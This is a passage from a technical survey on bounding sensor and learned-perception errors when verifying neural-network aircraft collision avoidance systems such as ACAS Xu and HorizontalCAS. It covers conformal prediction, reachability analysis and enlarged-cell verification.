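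### Converting the errors to network inputs

Position reports bound an error in feet, but most ACAS Xu networks take range and bearing as inputs. If the true position is within *r* feet of the estimate and the estimated range is ρ, the range is wrong by at most *r* and the bearing by at most arcsin(*r*/ρ). The table applies these bounds to the two radii in the rule, ignoring the ownship's position error.

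| Estimated range | Bearing error from 304 ft | Bearing error from 1,215 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 0.9° | 3.5° |
| 5,000 ft | 3.5° | 14.1° |
| 2,000 ft | 8.7° | 37.4° |
| 1,000 ft | 17.7° | any direction |

A bearing interval that is sound at long range is therefore too narrow at short range. If a sensor measures the bearing directly, its angular error stays the same at every range, and the sideways error shrinks as the range decreases. A 10 degree error is 799 ft at a range of 4,600 ft but 174 ft at 1,000 ft. The best choice of network inputs therefore depends on the sensor. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks take the distances ahead and to the side, so the error set for position reports stays nearly the same size at every range, apart from the effect of errors in the ownship's heading.

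Bearings also wrap around behind the aircraft, where 180 degrees and −180 degrees are the same direction. If the estimate is 178 degrees with an error of up to 4 degrees, the possible bearings run from 174 to 180 and from −180 to −178 degrees. The check must treat these as two intervals, because a single interval containing both would run from −180 to 180 degrees and include every direction. The jump may also affect the networks' advisories. Bak and Tran found a simulated encounter in which the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the bearing wrapped, a few seconds before an NMAC. They consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause.

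The relative heading comes from the direction of the intruder's velocity, so the heading error depends on the intruder's speed. The rule requires a velocity accuracy better than 10 metres per second, or 33 ft/s. An error of that size turns the apparent direction by up to 3 degrees for an intruder flying at 600 ft/s and up to 19 degrees for one flying at 100 ft/s.

The time to loss of vertical separation, τ, is harder to bound because it is a distance divided by a speed. Suppose the aircraft have 1,000 ft of vertical distance left before they lose separation, and their estimated vertical closing speed is 20 ft/s, with an error of up to 10 ft/s. The estimated τ is then 50 seconds, but the true value could be anywhere from 1,000/30 = 33 seconds to 1,000/10 = 100 seconds. Bak and Tran list separate networks for τ values of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Whether the system rounds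 τ down or to the nearest of these values, a τ between 33 and 100 seconds could select any of the last five networks. A check that considers only the network for 50 seconds could miss that the true state falls under another network, which has its own cells and permitted advisories.

Approximating τ by a straight line at the estimate and scaling the error by the line's slope, as engineers often do, would give the wrong interval here. The slope is 1,000/20², or 2.5 seconds for each ft/s, so this method gives 50 ± 25 seconds and misses everything from 75 to 100 seconds. The approximation gets worse as the closing speed falls, and if the estimated speed is 10 ft/s with the same error, τ has no upper limit. Position reports help little because, according to the FAA guidance, ADS-B has no accuracy code for vertical rate.

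Other time estimates behave similarly. Fazlur Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification on state-based conflict detection and resolution algorithms*, used analytical approximations and random simulation to study how Gaussian position and velocity errors affect the predicted time to closest approach between drones. For a given position error, the error in this time is inversely proportional to the relative speed. A position error with a standard deviation of 100 ft along the direction of relative motion produces a standard deviation in the predicted time of 0.12 seconds at a relative speed of 852 ft/s, but 2 seconds at 50 ft/s. The time to closest approach is therefore harder to predict in slow encounters, although they leave more time to act.

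### Delay

The accuracy radius describes the position at the moment it was valid, but the aircraft have moved by the time the network receives that position. If two aircraft approach head-on at 426 ft/s each, they close at 852 ft/s, so a range that is 0.1 seconds old is about 85 ft too long.

The ADS-B rule allows 2 seconds between measuring a position and transmitting it. The aircraft must extrapolate its position to correct for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds, but may leave up to 0.6 seconds uncorrected. In that time the intruder flies 256 ft. If the ownship's position is equally late, the range is 511 ft too long, which is more than the horizontal limit for an NMAC.

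Extrapolation removes most of this error as long as the intruder flies straight. Even if the intruder turns at 3 degrees per second, extrapolating over the remaining 1.4 seconds leaves an error of only about 22 ft at 426 ft/s. The uncorrected part is more serious, and because it comes from old data, it always makes an approaching intruder seem farther away than it is. A designer who knows the range of possible delays can shift the error set to match, which keeps it smaller than a symmetrical set that covers the same errors.

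The receiving side adds further delays. An airborne aircraft transmits its position once a second, so the latest report is a second older just before the next one arrives. Temizer and colleagues' transponder model also misses 1% of detections, and each miss adds another second. The tracker fills these gaps with predictions, so its uncertainty has to grow until the next measurement arrives. A fixed *E* has to cover the longest gap after which the system still uses the track.

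### A bound that must hold for a whole encounter

The system repeats its check every second, so the probabilities accumulate. If a bound holds with probability 95% at each check and the errors are independent, it holds at all 60 checks in a minute with probability

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

In 19 encounters out of 20, the true state is outside the bound at least once. To make the bound hold throughout an encounter with 95% probability, the designer can limit the failure probability of each check to 0.05/60, or about one in 1,200. For one Gaussian quantity, this means a limit of 3.3 standard deviations instead of 2. Five quantities at 60 checks give 300 ways to fail, which raises the limit to about 3.8 standard deviations. Widening the bound this far is practical if the distribution is Gaussian, but these limits depend on the tail of the distribution, where the evidence is weakest.

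Real sensor errors are correlated from one second to the next. Stroeve models each error as a bias, drawn once at the start of the encounter, plus jitter in which each value depends partly on the previous one. Three simple cases illustrate how this correlation changes the result. In each case, the bound still holds 95% of the time at any single check.

| How the error varies | Chance that the bound holds for all 60 seconds | Average time outside the bound | When the failures occur |
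|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each second | 5% | 3 seconds | mostly single seconds |
| Constant for 10 seconds at a time | 74% | 3 seconds | runs of at least 10 seconds |
| Constant for the whole encounter | 95% | 3 seconds | all 60 seconds, in one encounter out of 20 |

Correlation makes it far more likely that the error stays within the bound for an entire encounter, but it doesn't make the system safer. The average time outside the bound is the same in all three cases, and correlation concentrates it in fewer encounters. If a single check goes wrong, the system may correct its advisory a second later, but a constant error makes every check go wrong in the same way.

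Correlation can also make the bound wrong. If ten bearing readings each have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 3.2 degrees. A designer who assumes independence would therefore set the tracker's two-standard-deviation limit at 6.3 degrees. If all ten readings share the same error, the average is no more accurate than a single reading, and the 6.3 degree limit covers only 47% of cases. The bearing errors of transponder sensors are partly correlated. A filter can estimate the correlated part of the error as an extra quantity, but the designer then needs to know how quickly that part changes.

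The same issue affects methods that rely on repeated chances to detect a conflict. Fazlur Rahman and colleagues compute the probability that a system never detects a conflict by multiplying the probabilities of missing it at each update. If the system has an independent 50% chance of detecting the conflict at each update, it misses the conflict at all five of five updates about 3% of the time. But if the position error stays the same throughout, a miss at the first update may mean a miss at all five.

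### How a bad bound shows itself

The system can't compare its estimate with the true state in flight, but it can compare each new measurement with the tracker's prediction. The difference is called the innovation. In the Kalman example, the prediction had a standard deviation of 80 ft and the sensor 50 ft, so the innovation should have a standard deviation of √(80² + 50²) = 94 ft. An innovation of 300 ft or more, at least 3.2 times that, should happen about once in 700 updates. If it happens often, some assumption is wrong. In set-membership estimation, an empty intersection similarly proves that a limit is false. In the earlier example, a reading of 4,550 ft would have left no possible distance.

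Smaller faults take longer to find. A common test squares each innovation, divides it by its expected variance and adds up the results over a window. If the model is correct, the sum for 20 updates of a single quantity averages 20 and lies between 9.6 and 34.2 in 95% of windows. If the innovations are 1.5 times as large as the model predicts, the sum averages 45 but still falls within that range in about one window in four. Collecting the 20 updates takes 20 seconds, a third of the last minute. A large sum also doesn't identify the fault, because an intruder that starts to turn produces large innovations too.

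Another test checks whether innovations are correlated over time. In a well-designed filter, one innovation doesn't help predict the next, so a run of innovations with the same sign suggests a correlated error or a wrong motion model. This works for errors that last a few seconds. If the error hardly changes during the encounter, the estimate and the next prediction both shift by the amount of the error, and the innovations look normal again.

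The tracker therefore cannot detect a constant altimeter bias. Stroeve simulated two aircraft in level flight, one 84 ft above the other. Without sensor errors, TCAS II advised the upper aircraft to climb and the lower one to descend. In one run with errors, it gave the opposite advisories, probably because the altitude errors made the upper aircraft appear to be the lower one. The aircraft crossed and passed 516 ft apart vertically instead of 684 ft. A tracker could miss such errors because each altitude reading could agree with the one before it.

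To detect a bias, the system needs a second source with different errors. Katz and colleagues note that before a collision avoidance system uses ADS-B reports, it must validate them by interrogating the intruder's transponder. This can expose a faulty or falsified position, even one that moves smoothly and would pass every innovation test. But the validation is only as precise as the second source. With the errors in Temizer and colleagues' model, the interrogation is accurate to about 50 ft in range and 10 degrees in bearing. At a range of 20,000 ft, a report with the correct range could place the intruder 3,500 ft to one side of its true position and still be only one standard deviation from the measured bearing.

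RAIM has the same limitation inside the satellite receiver. It detects a faulty satellite when that satellite's signal is inconsistent with the others, so it can miss an error that affects them all alike. Even when only one signal is faulty, the FAA guidance allows RAIM to miss the fault in up to one case in a thousand. The quality codes are not an independent check, because an aircraft that broadcasts a false position also broadcasts the codes for that position.

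Some faults are easier to find on the ground. The FAA's *PAPR User's Guide* describes a report on an aircraft's ADS-B performance during a particular flight. The report identifies the broadcast values that failed to meet the standards, and maintenance staff can use it to correct a bad installation before the next flight. It is typically available an hour after the flight, so it can't help another aircraft that relied on those values in the air.

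Designers can also test the error bound in simulation, where the true state is known, or in flight trials, where a more accurate reference system measures it. They compute (*x* − *x̂*)ᵀ *P*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̂*) at each update and count how often it exceeds *k*. A 95% region should miss the true state in about 5% of updates, and a higher rate shows that the region is too small. In simulation, the errors come from the designer's own sensor model, so the test can reveal a badly tuned filter but not a bias that the model leaves out. Flight trials include real errors, but only those of the aircraft and conditions in the trial. To demonstrate a failure rate of one in ten million, designers would need at least tens of millions of independent samples, and an hour of flight supplies far fewer than 3,600 because the errors are correlated.

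## Bounding the error of a learned perception component

Engineers can trace errors in radar and satellite positions to known causes, such as signal delays. An aircraft avoiding a glider without a transponder may have only a camera to detect it. A second neural network must then turn each image into the position and heading that the verified controller takes as input. This network's error depends on anything that changes the image, including haze, glare and the terrain behind the glider.

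Vision-based landing works in a similar way. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), a network locates landmarks such as the four runway corners in a camera image, and a geometric calculation converts their places in the image into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A Kalman filter can combine this position with other measurements, but it needs an estimate of how large the network's errors are.

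### Why there is usually no worst-case bound

A designer can rarely derive the largest possible error from a model of the sensor, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Physical models of a camera or a laser scanner leave out effects such as stray reflections. A generative network can learn to imitate real images, but a bound derived from it covers only the images it generates, and nobody can be sure that these match reality.

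Another option is to verify the perception network against small changes in each pixel. But Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel in the image. To cover such a change, the allowance for each pixel would have to be so wide that the proof would be useless.

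Estornell and colleagues obtain worst-case guarantees when the image is a known function of the state. They divide a simulated scene into parts, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and work out how each part moves in the image as the state changes. This gives limits on every pixel for a range of states, and a verifier can carry those limits through the controller and the equations of motion. The method worked on three simple simulated tasks. A real image also depends on light, weather and background, which no formula can derive from the aircraft's state.

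### A bound from held-out errors

Without a worst case, the designer can measure the network's errors on examples and use them to bound the next error. Split conformal prediction does this without assuming a Gaussian or any other particular distribution:

1. Collect *N* images for which the true state is known, from a simulator or an accurate reference system. None of them may have been part of the network's training data.
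2. Run the network on each image and compute an error score, such as the distance between the estimated and the true position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a permitted failure rate α. The bound *q* is the score with rank ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this rank is larger than *N*, there is no finite bound.

The score of a new image, *s*, then satisfies

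P(*s* ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the new score and the *N* calibration scores are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

With 199 calibration errors and α = 5%, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest calibration error. Because the errors are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all 200 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It is within the bound if it takes one of the first 190 places, so the probability is 190/200, or 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. If the 190th smallest calibration error is 100 ft, the error set *E* is a circle with a radius of 100 ft.

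The score determines the shape of *E*. For a controller with five inputs, the designer can divide the error in each input by a typical size σᵢ, fixed beforehand, and take the largest of the five results as the score. *E* is then a box that extends *q*σᵢ on either side of zero in each input. A single quantile covers all five inputs jointly, so the designer doesn't need to divide the failure rate among them.

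The score must also measure an error in the state. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the box a network draws around a runway in an image. The guarantee is about the runway's position in the image, so a designer who wants an error set in feet still has to convert it.

### What the 95% averages over

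The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. One set of 199 errors may contain few large ones and give a bound that is too small, while another may give a bound larger than necessary. For a continuous error distribution, the bound's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and about 46% of sets give a bound with true coverage below 95%.

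A designer with only one calibration set may want more assurance than this. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a two-level guarantee that coverage is at least 1 − α for all but a fraction β of calibration sets. With 199 errors and both α and β at 5%, their most exact version uses the 195th smallest error as the bound instead of the 190th. It needs at least 59 errors to give a finite bound at these settings, and 2,995 if α is 0.1%.

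The 95% is also an average over states. Suppose 90% of images show the intruder against clear sky, where the error never exceeds the bound, and 10% show it against terrain, where the error exceeds the bound half the time. Coverage is then 95% overall but only 50% against terrain. Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for each input is generally unattainable without assumptions about the distribution. The calibration data rarely contain the same state twice, so they are not enough to estimate how much the error varies at any one state.

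The run-time check selects states too. If the error is outside *E* in 5% of all checks, and half of all checks pass, including all of that 5%, then the error is outside *E* in 10% of the passed checks.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound for all states has to be large enough for the difficult ones, so it is wider than necessary elsewhere. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing the state space into regions, each with its own bound. Geng and colleagues extended the method later that year.

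Their calibration data consist of trajectories, each a complete run of the system. The method cuts the state space into *M* boxes and gives box *i* a failure probability αᵢ, so that these add up to α. The score of a trajectory in a box is the largest perception error that occurred while the true state was there. Conformal prediction then turns these scores into a bound ηᵢ for the box. The probability that the error exceeds the local bound anywhere along a new trajectory is at most

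α₁ + α₂ + … + α_M = α.

If the designer scores each trajectory by its largest error over time, α does not have to be divided among the time steps as well. With 90 steps and α = 5%, separate bounds for each step would each have a failure probability of one in 1,800, and conformal prediction would need at least 1,799 trajectories to give finite bounds. With one score per trajectory, it needs only 19. If seven regions share α equally, each region needs at least 139 trajectories that pass through it.

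#### Choosing the regions

Geng and colleagues choose the cuts and the failure probabilities together by minimising

*L* = Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ *w*ᵢ ηᵢ,

where the inner sum runs over all data points in region *i*, *t* is the time step of each point, *w*ᵢ is the number of points in the region, and γ is slightly below 1. Bounds in frequently visited regions therefore count more, and so do bounds that apply early in a trajectory, because early uncertainty grows as the calculation continues.

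The loss changes abruptly when a cut moves past a data point, so gradient-based methods do not work. Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, each with equal failure probabilities. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half, combines pairs of survivors into new candidates, and changes some cuts and probabilities at random. It also repairs candidates that have duplicate cuts or probabilities that do not sum to α.

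The final bounds cannot be computed from the trajectories that guide this search. The algorithm favours cuts that happen to give small errors on those trajectories, so these errors are no longer exchangeable with errors on new trajectories. Geng and colleagues therefore compute the bounds from a separate set.

#### Combining the bounds with reachability

For each time step, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in. It starts from all possible initial states, adds every perception error that the local bound allows, and computes all the control actions and next states that could result. If every error stays within its bound, the true state cannot leave these sets. They therefore contain the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − α.

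Each region has its own bound, so a reachable set that extends over several regions splits into branches. To limit computing time, Geng and colleagues group similar branches and replace each group with one enclosing set. The result is less precise because the enclosing set is larger than the branches it replaces.

They tested the method in two simulations, each with 4,000 trajectories, half of them reserved for testing. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a network estimates the car's position from an image. In the other simulation, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using a laser scanner, and a network and a particle filter estimate its heading and distance from a reference path. The baseline was a conformal method by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues whose bounds vary with time instead of state. The table compares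 the configurations with the smallest reachable sets, all with a 95% target.

| Test and method | Total size of reachable sets | Computing time | Test trajectories within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.360 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 196 hours | 94.6% |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 213 hours | 97.5% |

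In Mountain Car, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total, and the largest set at any single step was 35% smaller. This took five times as much computing time. The size of the sets depended on the number and placement of the regions. With only two regions, the sets were far larger than the baseline's. When Waite and colleagues used seven regions of equal size, the largest reachable set was 0.203 wide, compared with 0.115 when the genetic algorithm chose the regions.

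The gain for the racing car was slight. The total area shrank by 0.5%, and the provable distance from the wall rose from about 20 cm to about 21 cm. With equal failure probabilities, the nine-region sets were a little larger than the baseline's. The regional bounds covered more than the targeted 95% of test trajectories, which Geng and colleagues attribute to adding up the failure probabilities as though no two regions ever failed together.

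#### Using regional bounds in flight

Reachability analysis works with sets of true states, so it always knows which regional bound applies. A run-time check has only the estimate, and looking up the bound for the estimate's region can give the wrong answer. Suppose the error is at most 40 ft when the intruder is less than 4,500 ft ahead and at most 100 ft beyond that. For an estimate of 4,450 ft, the nearer region's bound gives possible distances of 4,410 to 4,490 ft, all in cell C of the earlier example. But an intruder at 4,520 ft could also produce this estimate, because an error of 70 ft is allowed there. The possible-state set must include every state whose own bound permits the estimate:

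*S*(*x̂*) = { *x* : ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ η(*x*) },

where η(*x*) is the bound for the region that contains *x*. In the example this adds the distances from 4,500 to 4,550 ft, which lie in cell D.

### When flight differs from calibration

All these guarantees require the errors in flight to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. This may not hold, because successive camera frames are nearly identical and so have nearly identical errors, and because the aircraft may meet weather, runways or intruders that were absent from the calibration data.

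Geng and colleagues' Mountain Car test addresses only part of this objection. They trained the network on images with varied contrast and ran it on blurred images to show that the method works when conditions change after training. But the calibration images had the same blur as the test images. The experiment shows that calibration can account for a network's poor performance in new conditions if the calibration data come from those conditions.

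#### Whole trajectories as examples

Scoring whole trajectories solves the problem of similar frames, because the errors within a flight can depend on each other in any way as long as the flights are exchangeable. However, 199 scores now require 199 flights, whereas 199 frames might have come from a few seconds of video. The bound is also wider because it has to cover the largest error of an entire flight.

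The trajectories must also come from the controller that will be used, because its actions determine which states the aircraft visits. This is difficult for a system with a fallback, because the error bound affects when the run-time check fails, a failure triggers the fallback, and the fallback changes the trajectory and therefore the errors. The designer has to finalize the complete system first and then confirm on new trajectories that the bound still holds. Waite and colleagues left calibration with a different controller, and the step from simulation to reality, for future work.

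#### Allowing for a limited shift

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) defines the loss of coverage when conditions change as the share of calibration errors within the bound minus the share of flight errors within it. If a 100 ft bound covers 95% of calibration errors in clear air but 80% of flight errors in haze, the loss is 15 percentage points. A designer who knows in advance how large the shift could be can enlarge the bound to compensate.

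Long and colleagues consider a shift that changes each error by at most a fixed amount. If haze adds no more than 20 ft to any error, raising the bound from 100 to 120 ft restores the guarantee. They also consider shifts in which a small fraction of errors can change by any amount. If that fraction is 3%, the designer needs 98% coverage on the calibration distribution to guarantee 95% in flight, so with 199 errors the bound becomes the 196th smallest error. If the fraction is 5% or more, no finite bound can guarantee 95% coverage.

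The size of the shift is hard to know. Long and colleagues suggest taking it from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or varying it to see how wide the bound becomes. Varying it gives no guarantee for the actual flight. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) measures the shift between whole trajectories instead of individual errors, but it also has to assume a limit on the shift.

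In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reduce the shift they have to allow for by using a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for the current conditions. Their system observes those conditions through a quantity such as traffic density or visibility. They add a margin for the difference between the generative model and reality. In a simulator, this method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed calibration set. Their bounds concern predictions of how other road users will move, but the same method could apply to a camera whose accuracy depends on visibility. The method fails if the errors depend on something the system does not observe, or if the margin is too small to cover the generative model's mistakes.

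Adaptive conformal methods widen the bound after an error exceeds it and narrow it after a run of successes. Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time, so the bound can be wrong at a critical moment. The methods also require checking afterwards whether each bound held. A motion prediction can be checked once the other vehicle moves, but the true state needed to check a perception system may never be available during the flight.

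#### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can reject an image when there are signs that the calibration no longer applies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists ranges for a landing approach, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees. It also describes monitors that check for inconsistent outputs, such as an object that suddenly appears between frames. A range check is limited because it tests estimates rather than true values. An aircraft can also be inside every range in weather that the calibration data never included.

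*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts the integrity test used in satellite navigation receivers to a network that locates points on a runway. The runway's four corners give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so a badly misplaced corner usually conflicts with the others. Like the satellite version, the test can miss an error that affects all the points consistently. For example, if the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, the four corners may fit together well and still give the wrong position.

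A monitor that rejects images also changes which errors remain, so a designer who adds one should run it on the calibration data and compute the bound only from the images it accepts. A stricter monitor may allow a smaller bound, but it leaves the controller without a usable estimate more often.

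## Enlarging cells before verification

Once designers have an error set *E*, they can test the enlarged-cell condition on the ground by running the same verifier they use for ordinary cells on a larger box.

### The procedure

1. Divide the space of true states into cells and work out the permitted advisories *P*(*c*) for each cell *c*, for example with the "safeable" rule that Julian and colleagues used for VerticalCAS.
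2. Widen each cell by the error set. If the error in input *i* lies between −*a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, the limits [*l*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ] become [*l*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ].
3. For each advisory, use the verifier to find out whether the network gives it anywhere in the enlarged cell. If the verifier runs out of time, count the advisory as possible. The possible advisories form the set *A*(*c* ⊕ *E*).
4. Pass the cell if *A*(*c* ⊕ *E*) ⊆ *P*(*c*).

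Step 4 uses the enlarged cell to find the network's outputs but the original cell to find the permitted advisories, because sensor error changes the network's input but not the intruder's actual position. Requiring the advisory to be acceptable throughout the enlarged cell would also be safe, but stricter than necessary, since the states in the margin belong to neighbouring cells, which have their own tests.

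The margins need not be equal on both sides. Delay, for example, may require a wider margin on a cell's far side than on its near side.

Step 3 also has to cover every network that an error in τ, the time to loss of vertical separation, could select. If τ can be wrong by half a second, covering true values from 10 up to 15 seconds requires including the HorizontalCAS networks for 5, 10 and 15 seconds.

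### The procedure applied to C and D

Cell C measures 500 ft by 500 ft, and an error of up to 100 ft in each coordinate enlarges it to 700 ft by 700 ft. If the network gives only weak left and strong left in this larger box, C passes, because both are permitted in C. The network may give weak left at some estimates beyond 4,500 ft, but that turn is acceptable if the intruder is actually in C.

D fails, as before, because the network gives weak left at the estimate (4450, 1250).

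The procedure records the failure against D, even though the estimate that exposes it lies in C, because only an intruder in D is in danger from it. The results therefore apply to true states. If C passes, every intruder in C gets an acceptable advisory, but an estimate in C may still lead to an unacceptable advisory for an intruder in another cell.

### How the cost grows

If a cell has the same width *w* in each of *n* inputs and the margin on each side is *m*, enlargement multiplies its volume by (1 + 2*m*/*w*)ⁿ. For C, the factor is 1.4² = 1.96. With the same ratio of margin to width in the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, it is 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

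| Margin as a share of cell width | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| 20% (as for C) | 1.96 | 2.74 | 5.38 |
| 100% | 9 | 27 | 243 |

Volume only roughly predicts the verifier's running time. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) explains that many of a network's nodes behave linearly within a small box, so the verifier has fewer cases to consider than in a large one. The number of cells also rises steeply with the number of inputs. Julian's doctoral thesis, *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks* (2020), calls proofs of this kind intractable for networks that take images as input.

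### The HorizontalCAS experiment

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer tried enlarging cells on HorizontalCAS. Without sensor error, their 14.8 billion queries over 74.1 million cells had taken 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds each. To model sensor error, they moved each cell's limits on the intruder's position outward by 5% of the range to the cell's centre. At 10,000 ft, this adds 500 ft on every side, so a cell 100 ft wide becomes 1,100 ft wide and covers 121 times the area.

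Computing the advisories took about 100 times longer, roughly 22,700 CPU-hours. That is two and a half years on a single processor, though the queries are independent and can be split across many. The margin was not generous, since a bearing error of 10 degrees, one standard deviation in Temizer and colleagues' transponder model, moves the apparent position sideways by 17% of the range. The experiment also assumed no error in the relative heading or τ.

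Julian and Kochenderfer used the advisories in a reachability analysis to test whether an encounter can end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). With exact sensing, they had proved that it cannot, but the proof failed with the enlarged cells. They did not compare the advisories with permitted sets, so the experiment does not show how many HorizontalCAS cells would meet the enlarged-cell condition.

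#### Why the proof failed

Many enlarged cells allowed both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory was. This does not necessarily violate the enlarged-cell condition, because a turn to either side may be acceptable when the intruder is straight ahead. The problem arises if the system alternates between left and right.

The analysis assumes that an aircraft using HorizontalCAS flies at 200 ft/s and makes strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second. After 20 seconds of steady strong left, the ownship is about 2,150 ft to the side of its original course. If the advisory instead switches between strong left and strong right every second, the ownship flies almost straight and ends up only about 120 ft to the side, well within the 500 ft limit for an NMAC.

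Some of these alternating paths cannot occur, because the analysis is an over-approximation that includes everything the real system can do and some things it can't. For each cell, it assumes that any true state in the original cell could produce any advisory found in the enlarged one. In cell C, this would mean that an intruder 4,000 ft ahead could trigger the advisory the network gives at 4,600 ft, although the estimate for that intruder never exceeds 4,100 ft. After each second, the analysis also rounds the region the intruder could have reached outward to whole cells. These additions accumulate over the encounter.

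A failed proof is not evidence of a collision. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues analysed a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, assuming exact sensing. Their proof was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells but succeeded with 34.6 million cells and the same networks.

#### Evidence from actual collisions

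Showing that sensor error can cause a collision requires finding a sequence of errors that leads to one. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, searched for such sequences in the ACAS Xu networks. They started at a collision and worked backwards in time, using a verifier and a binary search at each step to find the smallest error that would make the network give each advisory. They always extended the path whose largest error so far was smallest, and stopped when that path reached a state from which the network would give "clear of conflict" twice in a row.

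The smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63% of each input's range, which is 2.3 degrees of bearing. When only the bearing was wrong, the smallest such error was 4.96 degrees. For comparison, a sideways error of 5% of the distance to the other aircraft is a bearing error of 2.9 degrees. The networks and error models differ, so this result does not show that HorizontalCAS is unsafe, but it makes it harder to attribute the failed proof to large cells alone.

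However, these are worst-case sequences. Most of the ACAS Xu paths needed an error at more than three-quarters of their steps, and no path relied on just one bad reading. Ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to produce such a sequence by chance, but an attacker who falsifies position reports could try to produce one.

#### Proposed remedies

Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily in the decision process that produces the table, or adding a rule that prevents repeated reversals during flight.

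The heavier penalty works because HorizontalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory. The network used after a strong left would switch to strong right only for a larger advantage, and the network used after a strong right would do the same for strong left. This moves the two networks' switching points farther apart. Once those points are more than twice the error limit apart, no single true position can trigger reversals in both directions. With a 5% error at 10,000 ft, the points would have to be more than 1,000 ft apart.

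The in-flight rule counts reversals and keeps the previous advisory if the network's new one would be a second reversal. Julian and Kochenderfer tested the rule on VerticalCAS with a pilot who responds up to three seconds late. Their analysis reached many NMAC states without the rule and none with it. They did not report a proof with either remedy under sensor error. The rule can also block a correct advisory, since a second reversal may be the right response to an intruder that has turned.

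#### Newer verifiers

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with the verifiers of 2025 and 2026. The annual competition for these tools still uses ACAS Xu, but with the original properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describe the same benchmark of ten properties and 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Some instances originally took days or never finished. The benchmark measures how well a tool handles a few difficult questions, while the sensor-error experiment consists of billions of mostly easy ones.

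A separate competition covers whole control systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) includes VerticalCAS among the competition's 12 benchmarks, but in its general formulation of these systems, the network receives the exact state. The HorizontalCAS networks are open source, so the work could be repeated.

### Choosing the margin and the cell size

The margin should match the type of error the sensor makes. A margin of 5% of the range suits an error in angle but not the error in satellite position reports. When the intruder is closer than 6,080 ft, the 5% margin is smaller than the 304 ft accuracy radius in the US rule, so the proof would fail to cover an ordinary position error in the part of the encounter where coverage matters most.

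Error bounds that vary by region are easy to use here because the procedure starts from the true state. The designer widens each cell by the largest bound that applies anywhere in it. Julian and Kochenderfer instead calculated the bound from the range to the cell's centre, which makes the margin slightly too small for states at the far corner. With a 5% error, a 500 ft cell centred 5,000 ft away gets a margin of 250 ft, but its far corner can be 5,354 ft away, where the error is 268 ft.

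Smaller cells give a more detailed map. Suppose the network switches from weak left to strong left at exactly 4,540 ft ahead. Intruders up to 4,640 ft ahead can then produce an estimate that triggers weak left, but those in the remaining 360 ft of cell D cannot. As one cell, all of D fails. If the designer cuts it into strips 100 ft deep, the three strips from 4,700 to 5,000 ft pass. Strips of 50 ft extend the passing part to 350 ft. The first 140 ft of D fail however thin the strips are, because the network's advisory can be wrong there.

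Enlarging each cell adds verification time, because the margin does not shrink with the cell. Enlarged C covers 490,000 square feet. If the designer first cuts C into 25 squares of 100 ft, each grows to 300 ft by 300 ft, and their areas total 2.25 million square feet, most of which is overlap that gets checked repeatedly.

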